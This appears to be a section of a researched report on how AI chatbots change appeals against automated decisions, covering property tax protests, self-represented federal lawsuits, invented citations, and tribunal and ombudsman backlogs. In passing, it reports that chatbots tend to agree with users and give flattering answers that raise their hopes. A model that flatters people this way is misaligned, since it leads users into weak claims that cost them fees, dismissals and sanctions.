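Households in the trial that didn't get the chatbot could still use ChatGPT, so the 9.1 points measure what a dedicated assistant adds to whatever AI people were already using. If better-off owners were more likely to use AI on their own, the trial would understate how much AI helps them.

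General chatbots can also be persuasive without being right. Wallet Hacks' *How I Used ChatGPT to Contest My Property Taxes* describes one homeowner's attempt in Howard County, Maryland. The state had multiplied the house's base cost by 1.60 for the county, 1.17 for quality and 1.10 for the neighbourhood. One of ChatGPT's points was that these factors together inflated the cost "dramatically", and they do roughly double it. But a factor above 1 is not necessarily an error, because it adjusts a standard building cost to local conditions. Its other point, that similar homes had not risen in price that fast, is a better argument if the sales support it.

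It also told the owner that successful appeals there typically cut the assessment by 5–15%, and that a 10% cut would be about $136,000, which implies an assessed value of roughly $1.4 million. Most homeowners probably don't know both what a multiplier is and where to find the assessor's worksheet, and a reduction that large is probably not typical either.

### People who have no appeal, and people who pay for other people's

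Renters tend to be poorer than owners, but no version of the chatbot can help them because they have no property tax assessment to dispute. Their landlords can appeal, and don't have to lower the rent if they win. The wiki summary cites research in Memphis, Tennessee, which found that institutional landlords of single-family homes appeal at about six times the rate of homeowners.

Appeals can also leave people who don't file worse off. Suppose a town needs to raise $1 million from 100 homes worth $200,000 and 100 homes worth $800,000. The tax rate is 1%, and owners of the cheaper homes pay $2,000 each. If half of the owners of the more expensive homes win a 10% cut in their assessed values, the rate has to rise to about 1.04% to raise the same $1 million. The winners' bills fall from $8,000 to $7,500, while the bill for each cheaper home rises to $2,083.

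Something like this has happened in Cook County. The Cook County Treasurer's Office calculated that reductions for businesses raised homeowners' taxes for 2021 to 2023 by about 7%. Lower-income, Black and Latino households, who contested their values far less often than wealthier white homeowners, bore a disproportionate share of the extra tax. The appeals process made the whole tax more regressive, meaning it took a larger share from people with less.

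How far this applies in Dallas depends on whether local governments raise their tax rates to make up for lost taxable value. Where they do, a free appeal tool can harm people who don't use it. Canceling one driver's parking ticket in Chicago doesn't raise another driver's fine. But if a chatbot leads to successful appeals mostly from owners of expensive homes, owners of cheaper homes who never file could end up with higher bills than they would have without it.

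## Going to court without a lawyer, with AI

Most disputes over automated decisions end at about the level of an online form, like the one a Dallas County owner can use to protest a home's value. But if an agency or insurer rejects an appeal, the person may have to sue. A Chicago driver who loses before a hearing officer can go to the county circuit court, and an American refused disability benefits can go to federal court once the agency's own appeals run out. Someone who goes to court without a lawyer is called a self-represented litigant, or a "pro se" litigant in the United States.

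### What a lawsuit asks of someone without a lawyer

To sue in a US federal court, a person has to show that the court has the power to hear the case, set out enough facts to make the claim plausible and follow rules that vary with the type of case. The $405 filing fee is about double what a typical state court charges. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) notes that judges have to read self-represented litigants' filings generously and that the federal courts publish blank complaint forms for common disputes. People without lawyers still do worse than people with them, even in the same court and type of case.

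When someone sues over a benefit refusal, the judge reviews the decision based on the agency's file. The person therefore has to find a legal error in that file, and a new account of their illness may not help.

People can also lose a lawsuit by not responding to it. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a Los Angeles tenant who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed. When his landlord sued, he missed the deadline to respond, which was in the fine print. Court clerks regularly see people struggle like this, but the law bars them from giving legal advice. A chatbot could probably have found the deadline if he had given it photos of the papers in time.

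### The court cases closest to automated decisions

US court records don't show whether a computer made the disputed decision, and most cases in the studies below are about other things, such as discrimination at work. A few categories are closer to disputes over automated decisions. For these, the table gives the share of cases in which someone had no lawyer in fiscal 2015 to 2022, before AI chatbots, using Shah and Levy's figures.

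| Kind of federal case | Decision it might contest | Self-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Employee benefit plans | A health plan's refusal to pay | 4.2% |
| Social Security disability | A refusal of benefits | 6.0–7.5% |
| Medicare | A refusal of coverage | 8.1% |
| Consumer credit | An error in a credit report | 9.2% |
| Freedom of information | A refusal or delay in releasing records | 14.5% |
| Civil rights (general) | Rarely an automated decision | 50.7% |

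Self-representation has grown mostly in categories where it was already common. Shah and Levy divided 86 case categories by their pre-AI rates of self-representation, calling the half with higher rates "simple" and the other half "complex". The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple half, which includes civil rights, consumer credit and freedom of information. It barely changed in the complex half, which includes the first three rows of the table. In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami found that the self-represented share in Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points.

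One likely reason is that disability claimants can usually get a lawyer without paying up front. Whatever the reason, the court figures are weak evidence about benefit and insurance appeals, but much better evidence of what generally happens when drafting becomes nearly free and the rest of a formal procedure stays the same.

### Twenty flat years, then a steep rise

Shah and Levy analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, which began in October 2004, leaving out prisoners' petitions and mass lawsuits. The share of self-represented cases stayed at about 11% through fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly flat. A second set of court records shows higher shares, about 14% before AI and just under 20% in 2025, but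 a similar rise.

*The New Pro Se* covers about 2.8 million filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025 and counts only plaintiffs, the people who bring a case. The share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it. The close match with Shah and Levy's 16.8% is partly a coincidence, because their figure covers one year and the 16.94% is an average over nearly three. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

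Nearly all the growth came from people who chose to sue. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual count from before AI.

These plaintiffs might otherwise not have sued, or they might have hired a lawyer. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) give a simple model of this choice in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. A person with a claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or drop it, and picks the option with the best average payoff. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins half the time, while the person alone wins one time in ten and puts in drafting effort worth $1,000. The best choice is then to drop claims below $10,000 and hire a lawyer for larger ones. If AI cuts the drafting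 effort to $200, suing alone becomes the best choice for claims between $2,000 and $12,000, most of which people would otherwise have dropped.

The model leaves out the court's $405 fee. Including it raises the bottom of that range from $2,000 to about $6,000, unless the court waives the fee. If a person without a lawyer wins only one time in thirty, suing alone is never the best choice, even if drafting is free.

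Most of the new plaintiffs also seem to be newcomers rather than people who dropped their lawyers. The number of cases brought by lawyers did not fall much, and Zhang and colleagues found that household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. Some people may still have dropped their lawyers, with other clients taking their place.

Cheap drafting can help people who are waiting on an agency take it to court, as in Vermont. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all of them from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide an overdue application. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit guide whose writer drafted the papers with Microsoft's free Copilot, then paid a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to check them, for a total of $555 with the court fee. People elsewhere also filed in Vermont because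 its court was small and fast, but removing Vermont from the data hardly changes the national rise in self-represented filings.

### What the 158% figure measures

The most quoted number from this research, a 158% increase in court activity, is easy to misread. It measures growth in docket entries, which are the motions, replies, orders, hearing dates and other events a court lists for each case. Shah and Levy counted the entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days, in the 54 of 94 federal districts with complete records. For cases filed between April and June 2025, entries per court were 158% above the pre-AI average.

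The 158% figure therefore combines two increases. The average self-represented case had 23.3 entries instead of 16.9, a rise of 38%, and each court had nearly twice as many of these cases (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). The figure is also for the latest quarter that the researchers could observe in full, while the average increase over the whole period from late 2022 was 64%. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* counts the extra cases twice, because it presents the 158% as a rise in activity within cases, on top of the growth in their number.

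Cases handled by lawyers also grew, from 18.2 entries each to 22.5. There are many more of these cases, so they probably added about as many new entries overall as the self-represented cases did. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to describing people without lawyers as a "burden" on the courts, and this rough calculation partly supports that objection. Lawyers use AI as well, and each side's longer filings give the other more to answer.

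Entries are also only a rough measure of work, since a one-line scheduling notice counts as much as a 30-page ruling. So far the extra activity has not measurably slowed the courts. The share of self-represented cases finished within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so researchers have no comparable group without AI. Shah and Levy say they do not claim to identify a causal effect, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". They point to its timing, its spread across the country and its concentration in cases where writing a complaint is most of the work. *The New Pro Se* finds that the self-represented share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points annually before ChatGPT and by 3 points annually afterwards. The trend steepened rather than jumping suddenly, which fits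 a technology that people adopt gradually.

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, which is the closest any of these studies comes to using a control group. By fiscal 2025, the self-represented share had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for an upward trend that had already begun. The three researchers work for an AI company, micro1, but their court results come from public records.

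This comparison helps rule out changes that affect everyone who uses a particular court, such as a new filing system. It can't rule out changes that affect only people outside prison, and the main rival explanations involve such changes. Prisoners also already filed nearly all of their petitions without lawyers, so the share filed without lawyers had little room to rise.

The first rival explanation is money. Georgetown Law points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that US household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. It also calculates that self-represented federal filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, too early for chatbots to be the cause. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts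 makes a similar argument but puts the rise at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, probably because the two used different data.

Debt lawsuits can't explain most of the recent rise, because people sued over debts are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still produce more plaintiffs, such as people who lost a job and blamed discrimination. But Zhang and colleagues found that the self-represented share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, including during the Great Recession.

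Georgetown Law's other explanation is that the federal government stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost 70% of its lawyers. People who would once have relied on these agencies may have gone to court themselves. This could explain only part of the rise, because self-represented filings had already grown by about 8,300 a year by September 2024, before the change of government. But weaker enforcement may account for some of the further increase of 10,000 in fiscal 2025.

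The last objection concerns the evidence that AI wrote the complaints. Shah and Levy ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. Georgetown Law replies that the published test of Pangram did not cover legal writing, and that detectors wrongly flag writing by people who use English as a second language and miss reworded AI text.

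Shah and Levy's own sample answers the point about false alarms fairly well. Of the 800 complaints filed from 2019 to 2022, Pangram flagged one, so ordinary legal prose does not seem to set it off. Missed AI text would make the true share higher than 18%, not lower. But the sample came from an archive that lawyers and journalists fill, and people without lawyers are under-represented in it. It therefore provides little reassurance about plaintiffs who are not native speakers, and no direct estimate of how many self-represented people use AI. (Georgetown Law treats the 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings, but they include lawyers' work.)

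AI probably caused a large part of the increase. None of the objections explains why the rise started when it did, was limited to plaintiffs and was concentrated in cases that depend on drafting. Hard times and weaker enforcement may have added to it. As Tashea told Law360 Pulse, nobody has yet shown how many of these cases would not have come to court without AI.

### Who the new plaintiffs are

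Federal courts don't record plaintiffs' incomes, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Cohen-Sasson linked 12,451 self-represented complaints in two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases, to court records. He flagged a complaint as AI-like if it had unusually even sentence lengths, many words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. After subtracting the share of older complaints that also met these criteria, he estimated that AI had visibly shaped 13.9% of the complaints that people wrote without a court form.

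In *The New Pro Se*, 79.4% of the complaints flagged as AI-written came from plaintiffs who were new to the data, compared with 70.2% of the others. Serial litigants are therefore unlikely to account for most of the AI-written complaints. But "new" only means that the plaintiff's name had not appeared in those two categories since 2018. This measure misses earlier suits in state court, and it might count a first-time plaintiff with a common name as a repeat litigant.

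Being new to court also doesn't show how wealthy a plaintiff is. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities that had rejected the son. If the son's name had not appeared before, the case would look like the new access that the figures suggest, but most people don't have a Google manager in mind when they think of that. Cohen-Sasson also used names to infer gender, though they can't show income, and found slightly more women among the flagged plaintiffs (19.7% against 15.0%), a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

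Fee waivers are the closest thing to a measure of wealth. The share of all self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it, which on its own suggests that AI helped better-off people. But total filings rose so much that the number of waivers gives a different impression.

| Average filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
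| Self-represented, with a fee waiver | about 1,760 | about 2,310 | +31% |
| Self-represented, no fee waiver | about 2,400 | about 4,120 | +72% |
| With a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3% |

These figures combine the waiver rates with Cohen-Sasson's filing counts, so they are approximate. They suggest that filings by the poorest plaintiffs rose relative to filings by people with lawyers, but fell relative to filings by people in the middle, who could pay the $405 fee but had no lawyer. Whether the wealth gap in filing narrowed therefore depends on which groups one compares. Waiver rates also depend on how strict judges are and on who knows to ask for a waiver.

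Better data would not be hard to get. Plaintiffs without lawyers have to put their address on their court papers, so researchers could match complaints to census data on neighbourhood income, as Sutton and Tilahun did with ticketed drivers in Chicago.

### More citations but no more wins

The flagged complaints looked more professional, citing 6.0 legal authorities per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the other recent complaints. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered, at 47.8% compared with 39.0%.

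Win rates are too uncertain to compare. Law360 Pulse reports that plaintiffs won 6.4% of suits written with AI and 8.4% of the others. These rates cover only the few cases in which a judgment clearly went to one side, with 3 wins out of 47 and about 28 out of 333. One or two more wins among the AI-written suits would have reversed the order. Shah and Levy found that, among all self-represented cases that end within 180 days, plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers win outright less than 1% of the time.

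Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes after AI arrived. Among cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and losses fell from 19% to 13%. This study and Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* can both be right, because Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after AI arrived, while Cohen-Sasson compared AI-like complaints with others filed in the same years. If about 14% of complaints are AI-like and judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

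Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for the worse results. Federal judges look for facts that make a claim plausible, and chatbots are better at supplying citations than facts about someone's life. Drafting used to be hard enough to discourage people with weak claims, but it no longer is. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, whereas a lawyer might have told them not to sue.

A fourth possibility is that the flag picks out careless users. It detects visible chatbot style, so it catches people who paste in a draft unchanged and misses people who rewrite it in their own words and add their own facts. If careful users do better, the comparison understates how much AI can help someone who uses it well.

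People can also lose a good case by using AI badly. James Tyminski, a lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints against his firm's client, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Although his firm was on the other side, Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

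### Invented citations and their price

Chatbots sometimes cite court cases that do not exist. When 404 Media used a database of court cases involving AI errors, 804 of its 1,353 entries (59%) involved people without lawyers. This is far above their share of federal civil cases, though the database probably also covers courts where more people represent themselves.

Self-represented people have the same duty as lawyers to check their filings, but fewer means to do it. In New York, anyone who signs a court paper vouches for it, and under the state's model rule on AI, a judge who adopts the rule can hold a self-represented person to the same standard of review as a lawyer, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). The paper found no research on whether people without legal training can assess the quality of AI-written legal text. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that self-represented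 litigants have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

The penalties vary widely. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals warned a self-represented tenant about invented citations but did not fine him. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals ordered a self-represented man to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs after finding that only two of the 24 cases in his brief were genuine. He said that an online consultant had written the brief and that he had not known the consultant would use AI. The Chicago driver in the earlier example, who earns $18.64 an hour, would need more than three months of full-time work to earn $10,000. According to *Who Checks the Citations?*, courts have since made sanctions heavier because light ones did not deter people, but still apply them unevenly.

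Besides the financial cost, someone with a real grievance who angers a judge by filing too much may not get another hearing. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a plaintiff who refiled a lawsuit padded out with AI, along with 50 extra filings. The court dismissed the lawsuit and warned that it would shred any further filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota, dismissing another suit, wrote that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court".

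The easiest protection is to look up every case on a free site such as CourtListener, the source of the complaints in both studies. This takes a few minutes and catches most invented cases. It doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument, which is harder for someone without legal training to judge.

### State courts and courts abroad

Poorer people are much more likely to end up in a state court than a federal one. State courts handle over 90% of US civil litigation, including evictions, debts and traffic cases. Engstrom and Engstrom estimate in *The Making of the Access to Justice (A2J) Crisis* that one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed there each year.

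The first measurements of AI use in state trial courts came out in November 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed that year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. The team calibrated its own detector because ordinary ones work poorly on legal boilerplate. The increase was steepest among people without lawyers, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

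These two counties include much of Silicon Valley, so use is probably lower elsewhere. Signs of AI in a complaint also don't show whether the person would have sued without it, or won.

Poorer people in state courts are often the ones being sued, and the main danger for them is failing to answer the suit. A tool that writes complaints doesn't help with that. AI may make things worse if landlords and debt collectors use it to file more suits, and Georgetown Law cites evidence that corporate filers already use it in debt cases. In August, Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced trials in the Los Angeles eviction court that address the problem with AI checks for errors in the case, referrals to legal help and redesigned notices. The researchers are still preparing the trials, so there are no results yet.

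Evidence from other countries consists mostly of judges' remarks. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports an October 2026 ruling in which Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned litigants about irrelevant AI filings and said AI had created access-to-justice problems. She was concerned that one person's excessive filings take up time the court owes to others. Such remarks come from the worst cases judges see, so they are poor evidence of how most people use AI.

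### Does filing more count as better access?

Lawyers and scholars disagree about this partly because they mean different things by access. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting (the ability to produce a complaint and get into court) from access to a remedy. AI seems to have expanded access to drafting without improving anyone's odds of a remedy. He adds that being heard can matter to people even if they lose, and that more filings at the same success rate still produce more successes.

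In a typical quarter before AI, about 390 self-represented cases settled within 180 days of filing. By mid-2025, more than 900 did. Over the same period, quick dismissals rose from about 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500, or between two and three extra dismissals for every extra settlement. Each of those plaintiffs spent time on the case and may have paid the $405 filing fee, and a dismissal can stop someone from bringing the same claim again. The records don't include the value of the settlements.

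Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, worries that people may lose in the delivery of justice what they gain in access. Levy similarly told 404 Media that more people can get into court but may have to wait longer. Waits have not yet grown longer in federal courts, and while that remains true, the gains for new litigants have done little harm to others. One expert quoted in Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* argues that policymakers should consider people whose only alternative to a flawed tool is no help.

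On this evidence, the extra filing has improved access for a minority of the new plaintiffs, and the fee waivers suggest that many of them were not poor. The gain is modest largely because people without lawyers almost never win outright in federal court. UK disability claimants win around 70% of the appeals that reach a tribunal, usually without needing to cite case law. Free AI drafting would probably help correct many more errors there, even if the new appellants had weaker cases than the current ones.

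## How agencies, insurers and courts handle more appeals

Free AI drafting tools would correct more errors at a UK disability tribunal only if the tribunal could decide the extra appeals. In a hypothetical example, an appeal body decides 1,000 appeals a month, upholds half of them and has no backlog. The tools then raise filings to 1,600 a month, but the body has no money for more staff.

| Months after the rise | People waiting | Wait for a new filer |
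|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.6 months |
| 3 | 1,800 | 1.8 months |
| 6 | 3,600 | 3.6 months |
| 12 | 7,200 | 7.2 months |

The body still corrects 500 errors a month, so the extra appeals have only lengthened the wait. If only a quarter of them deserve to succeed, they displace stronger ones, and the body corrects fewer errors, about 406 a month.

Even so, the extra appeals can change who gets the corrections. Suppose all appeals are equally strong, and poorer people filed 300 of the original 1,000 and won 150 corrections a month. If they file 400 of the 600 new appeals, they get about 219 corrections. If they file only 120, they get about 131, fewer than before the tool existed.

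When capacity is fixed, the ratio of filing rates is therefore a better guide than usual. In the earlier invented example, the tool widened the difference in filing rates but raised the poorer group's share of all appeals from 14% to 19%. If the appeal body could decide no more appeals than before, the poorer group would get more corrections and the richer group fewer.

### Who can afford to wait

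Waiting for an appeal decision hurts people most when the agency withholds the disputed money until then. A family with two children whose Child Benefit stays stopped for 3.6 months is about £700 short. A family with savings can cover that, but one without may have to borrow or give up. Waits can be far longer. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that in 2017 injured US veterans waited five to seven years on average for a decision on a disability appeal, and that about 7% died while waiting.

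Waiting does little harm to people who pay only if they lose. A driver who contests a $60 ticket keeps the $60 until the hearing officer rules, even if the ticket was correct. Long queues therefore encourage weak appeals over fines, but they discourage strong appeals over benefits, which people may have to go without while they wait. Disputed medical bills fall somewhere in between, because a doctor or hospital may threaten a patient with debt collectors before the insurer has decided.

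The law can also make the other side pay while a case is pending. In Britain, workers who say they were sacked for whistleblowing or for some union activities can ask an employment tribunal for interim relief. If the tribunal agrees, the employer has to take the worker back or keep paying them until the full hearing. Interim relief protects people who cannot afford to wait, but AI has made it much easier to request.

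### Page limits and extra staff in Britain

Employment disputes are rarely about automated decisions, but the tribunals that hear them have published a lot about how they are coping. *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance from the two presidents of the Employment Tribunals, estimates that tribunals across Great Britain used to receive perhaps 20 applications for interim relief a year. Most offices now receive about 20 a month, often with signs of AI use. The law requires tribunals to hear these applications quickly, so they postpone other hearings. Most applications fail because the worker has to show a "pretty good chance of success", which judges interpret as closer to certain than to just more likely than not.

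Since June 2026 these hearings have lasted at most three hours except in unusual cases, with one hour for the judge to read the papers. Judges can limit pages and words, and parties who send too much must pick out their most important documents. The presidents do not object to AI in principle, but find that it often produces submissions that are too long and miss the main points.

The overall backlog of employment tribunal cases is also growing. At the end of March 2026, 64,000 single cases were open, up from 45,000 a year earlier (Dino, 2026, *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*). A five-day hearing in the London South region will probably take place in 2029, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' commentary. Nobody knows how much of the growth AI has caused, and a justice minister told Parliament in March that the government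 had made no formal assessment (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Employment Tribunals Service*).

The tribunals have also added some capacity. Since July, legal officers, who are not judges, have been able to issue some judgments and strike out claims that claimants have stopped pursuing, according to didlaw's *What functions do legal officers carry out* (2026). A judge supervises them under a practice statement from the Senior President of Tribunals (2026). Clarke (2025), the president for England and Wales, introduced explainer videos to help people make more focused claims, which should save time before the hearing.

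### Disclosing AI use in Australia

Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, received 30,000 to 31,000 applications a year until about three years ago. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, expected 53,000 to 54,000 in the year to June 2026, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). The Commission also has to cut its budget by about 11%, so it is worse off than the body in the invented example.

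Hatcher asked a chatbot what to do after a dismissal. Within ten minutes it had produced an application ready to file, and a minute later it produced a witness statement. It had invented most of the story from a few basic facts. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that Hatcher told barristers in Victoria that AI was "the only reasonable inference" to explain the growth in filings.

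The Commission's research makes a large effect plausible. About 40% of the 408 applicants it surveyed had used AI, and some 60% of those relied on a free version, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026). If 40% of all applicants used AI, that would be about 21,000 people, slightly fewer than the growth in applications. AI could explain most of the rise only if most of these people would not have applied without it. The true share of users may be higher, since Commission members noticed signs of AI in 50–75% of their cases.

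Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) summarises the researchers' view that AI adds claims by removing the effort that used to make some people give up, and by giving flattering answers that raise their hopes. They think it also directs people who don't qualify for an unfair dismissal claim towards a "general protections" claim, which can allege that an employer punished them for using a workplace right. For some of them this is presumably good advice that once required a lawyer.

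Hatcher (2026), in *President's statement*, published draft rules on AI in March, and the final version took effect on 20 October. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a document must say so and explain how, but disclosing it does not count against them. Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara (2026), in *Mopping up AI Slop*, explain that a person, not another AI tool, must check that everything is accurate and that every cited case supports the point. Witnesses can use AI to transcribe or translate their words but not to create facts. If someone breaks the rules, the Commission can disregard the document, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case.

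The Fair Work Commission has also redesigned its forms to ask for more detail, though Hatcher conceded that a cynic would expect AI to fill those in as well. The Commission announced in its *General Manager statement* (2026) that it would remove its paper dismissal forms. About 73% of dismissal applications already came through its website, and it wants nearly all of them to, with exceptions for people who need adjustments. It is considering an AI voice agent to sort helpline calls. Staff in a pilot try to contact both sides within 14 days to explain the law and settle the dispute informally, and early results suggest this finishes many cases quickly.

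### More complaints to ombudsmen

Ombudsman services investigate complaints about public bodies or companies, usually for free and without lawyers, which makes them one of the most useful options for poorer people with a dispute. They are also a good place to see what happens when demand rises faster than capacity.

England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman handles complaints about councils' decisions on matters such as housing, council tax and social care. According to its *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, complaints rose 33% in 2025–26, and those about benefits and tax rose 65%. The table combines these figures with others from Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services* and, for the year before, the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts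 2024-25*.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | about 20,800 | 27,625 |
| Investigated in detail | 4,441 | 4,335 |
| Upheld | 3,665 | 3,707 |
| Upheld per 100 received | 18 | 13 |

Almost 7,000 more complaints led to 42 more findings in people's favour. The two years' reports may count slightly differently, and some of the new complaints may have been premature or outside the ombudsman's powers, but the pattern is close to the one in the invented example. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributes the rise to a growing gap between what residents expect and what councils provide, so the rise is evidence about capacity more than about AI.

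Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, rose 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490, but inquiries rose only 19%, according to the European Ombudsman (2026). The Ombudsman partly attributes the rise in complaints to AI, because chatbots suggest the office to people looking for help. The office does not use AI to make decisions, Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* reports. In England and Wales, the Legal Ombudsman, who handles complaints about lawyers, received more than 14,000 new complaints in 2025–26 and resolved 8,199, according to Solicitor News' *Legal Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints*. The Law Society Gazette reports that complaints rose 37% while staff numbers rose about 4%, from 291 to 304.

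Agencies can sometimes handle more complaints without slowing down. In the Canadian province of Alberta, written complaints rose 41% in 2025–26, yet the Alberta Ombudsman closed 94% of complaints within three months, much as in earlier years. The office credits better procedures and staff training. It also launched an online checker that tells people whether it can investigate their problem, which is useful even to those it turns away. The 94% figure measures speed, not how many decisions were corrected, because a complaint can be closed without being upheld.

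### Which measures fall hardest on people without money

| Measure | Where | People it is likely to hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Page and time limits | British employment tribunals | Those who cannot tell which documents matter |
| Striking out inactive claims | British employment tribunals | Those who move often or miss letters |
| Disclosing and checking AI use | Fair Work Commission | Those with no legal training |
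| Online filing only | Fair Work Commission | Those without reliable internet |
| Restrictions on repeat filers | US federal courts | Those who cannot pay a lawyer to file properly |
| Higher fees | Proposed in Australia | Those on low incomes |

Page limits are probably the least harmful of these measures. A free chatbot can shorten a document as easily as lengthen it, and a short submission helps both the self-represented person and the judge. Requirements to check a submission's accuracy are harder to meet. A warehouse worker can confirm the date of their dismissal, but may not be able to judge whether a case supports a legal argument. They would often do better to leave out case law, since many disputes depend on what happened at work.

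A growing number of US courts have also warned self-represented people that using AI could lead to fines or dismissal, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. The Decoder reports that the Minnesota plaintiff whose further filings a judge promised to shred was living in his car. His lawsuit had no merit, but the order could also block a valid claim later.

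Fees are the bluntest measure. Australian employer groups have proposed that the Commission charge more and cap compensation, according to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent*. British employment tribunals charged up to £1,200 to bring and hear a claim between 2013 and 2017, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. When the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees, it noted that the share of successful claims had also fallen, so the fees had apparently not screened out weak claims.

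Early contact from staff requires almost nothing from claimants, and it could benefit those who know least about the process. But it uses staff time, which these bodies are short of.

### AI on the deciding side

If AI sped up decisions as well as appeals, the queue might not grow. The best test so far comes from Colorado, where state officials decide claims for unemployment benefits. If a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official sends them follow-up questions, which can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues trained a language model on past claims to suggest topics and draft these questions. In a randomised trial on past cases, they compared officials who used the model with officials who worked without it, and the state's quality reviewers scored the results.

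The officials liked the tool, and its questions were much better than those in the original case files. But officials who worked without AI in the trial did just as well and just as fast, perhaps because being in a trial made everyone more careful. An agency that compared the tool only with its old records would have wrongly concluded that AI had improved the work. The tool may have made officials more consistent, which matters to claimants whose result depends partly on who reads their file.

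The agency required all data to stay on its own systems, so the researchers used models they could run there instead of the strongest commercial ones. Better models might save time, but an agency that cannot send private files to outside companies may get those models later than the people appealing its decisions.

Courts face a similar delay. The Decoder reports that Shah and Levy, who studied US court filings, propose letting federal judges use AI to draft rulings, sending simple cases to lower-ranking judges, or creating a new court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI. The new court would shorten the queue, but people contesting an automated decision might then have their cases decided mostly by AI too.

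Companies can adopt AI faster. Ivtsan's industry commentary, *The Litigation AI Arms Race Has Already Started*, cites the consultancy Bain's finding that 78% of property and casualty insurers, which cover things like homes and cars, use generative AI in some way. The figure does not show how many use it to refuse claims or answer appeals. HRD reports that Australian employers increasingly answer dismissal claims using the same chatbots as their former staff.

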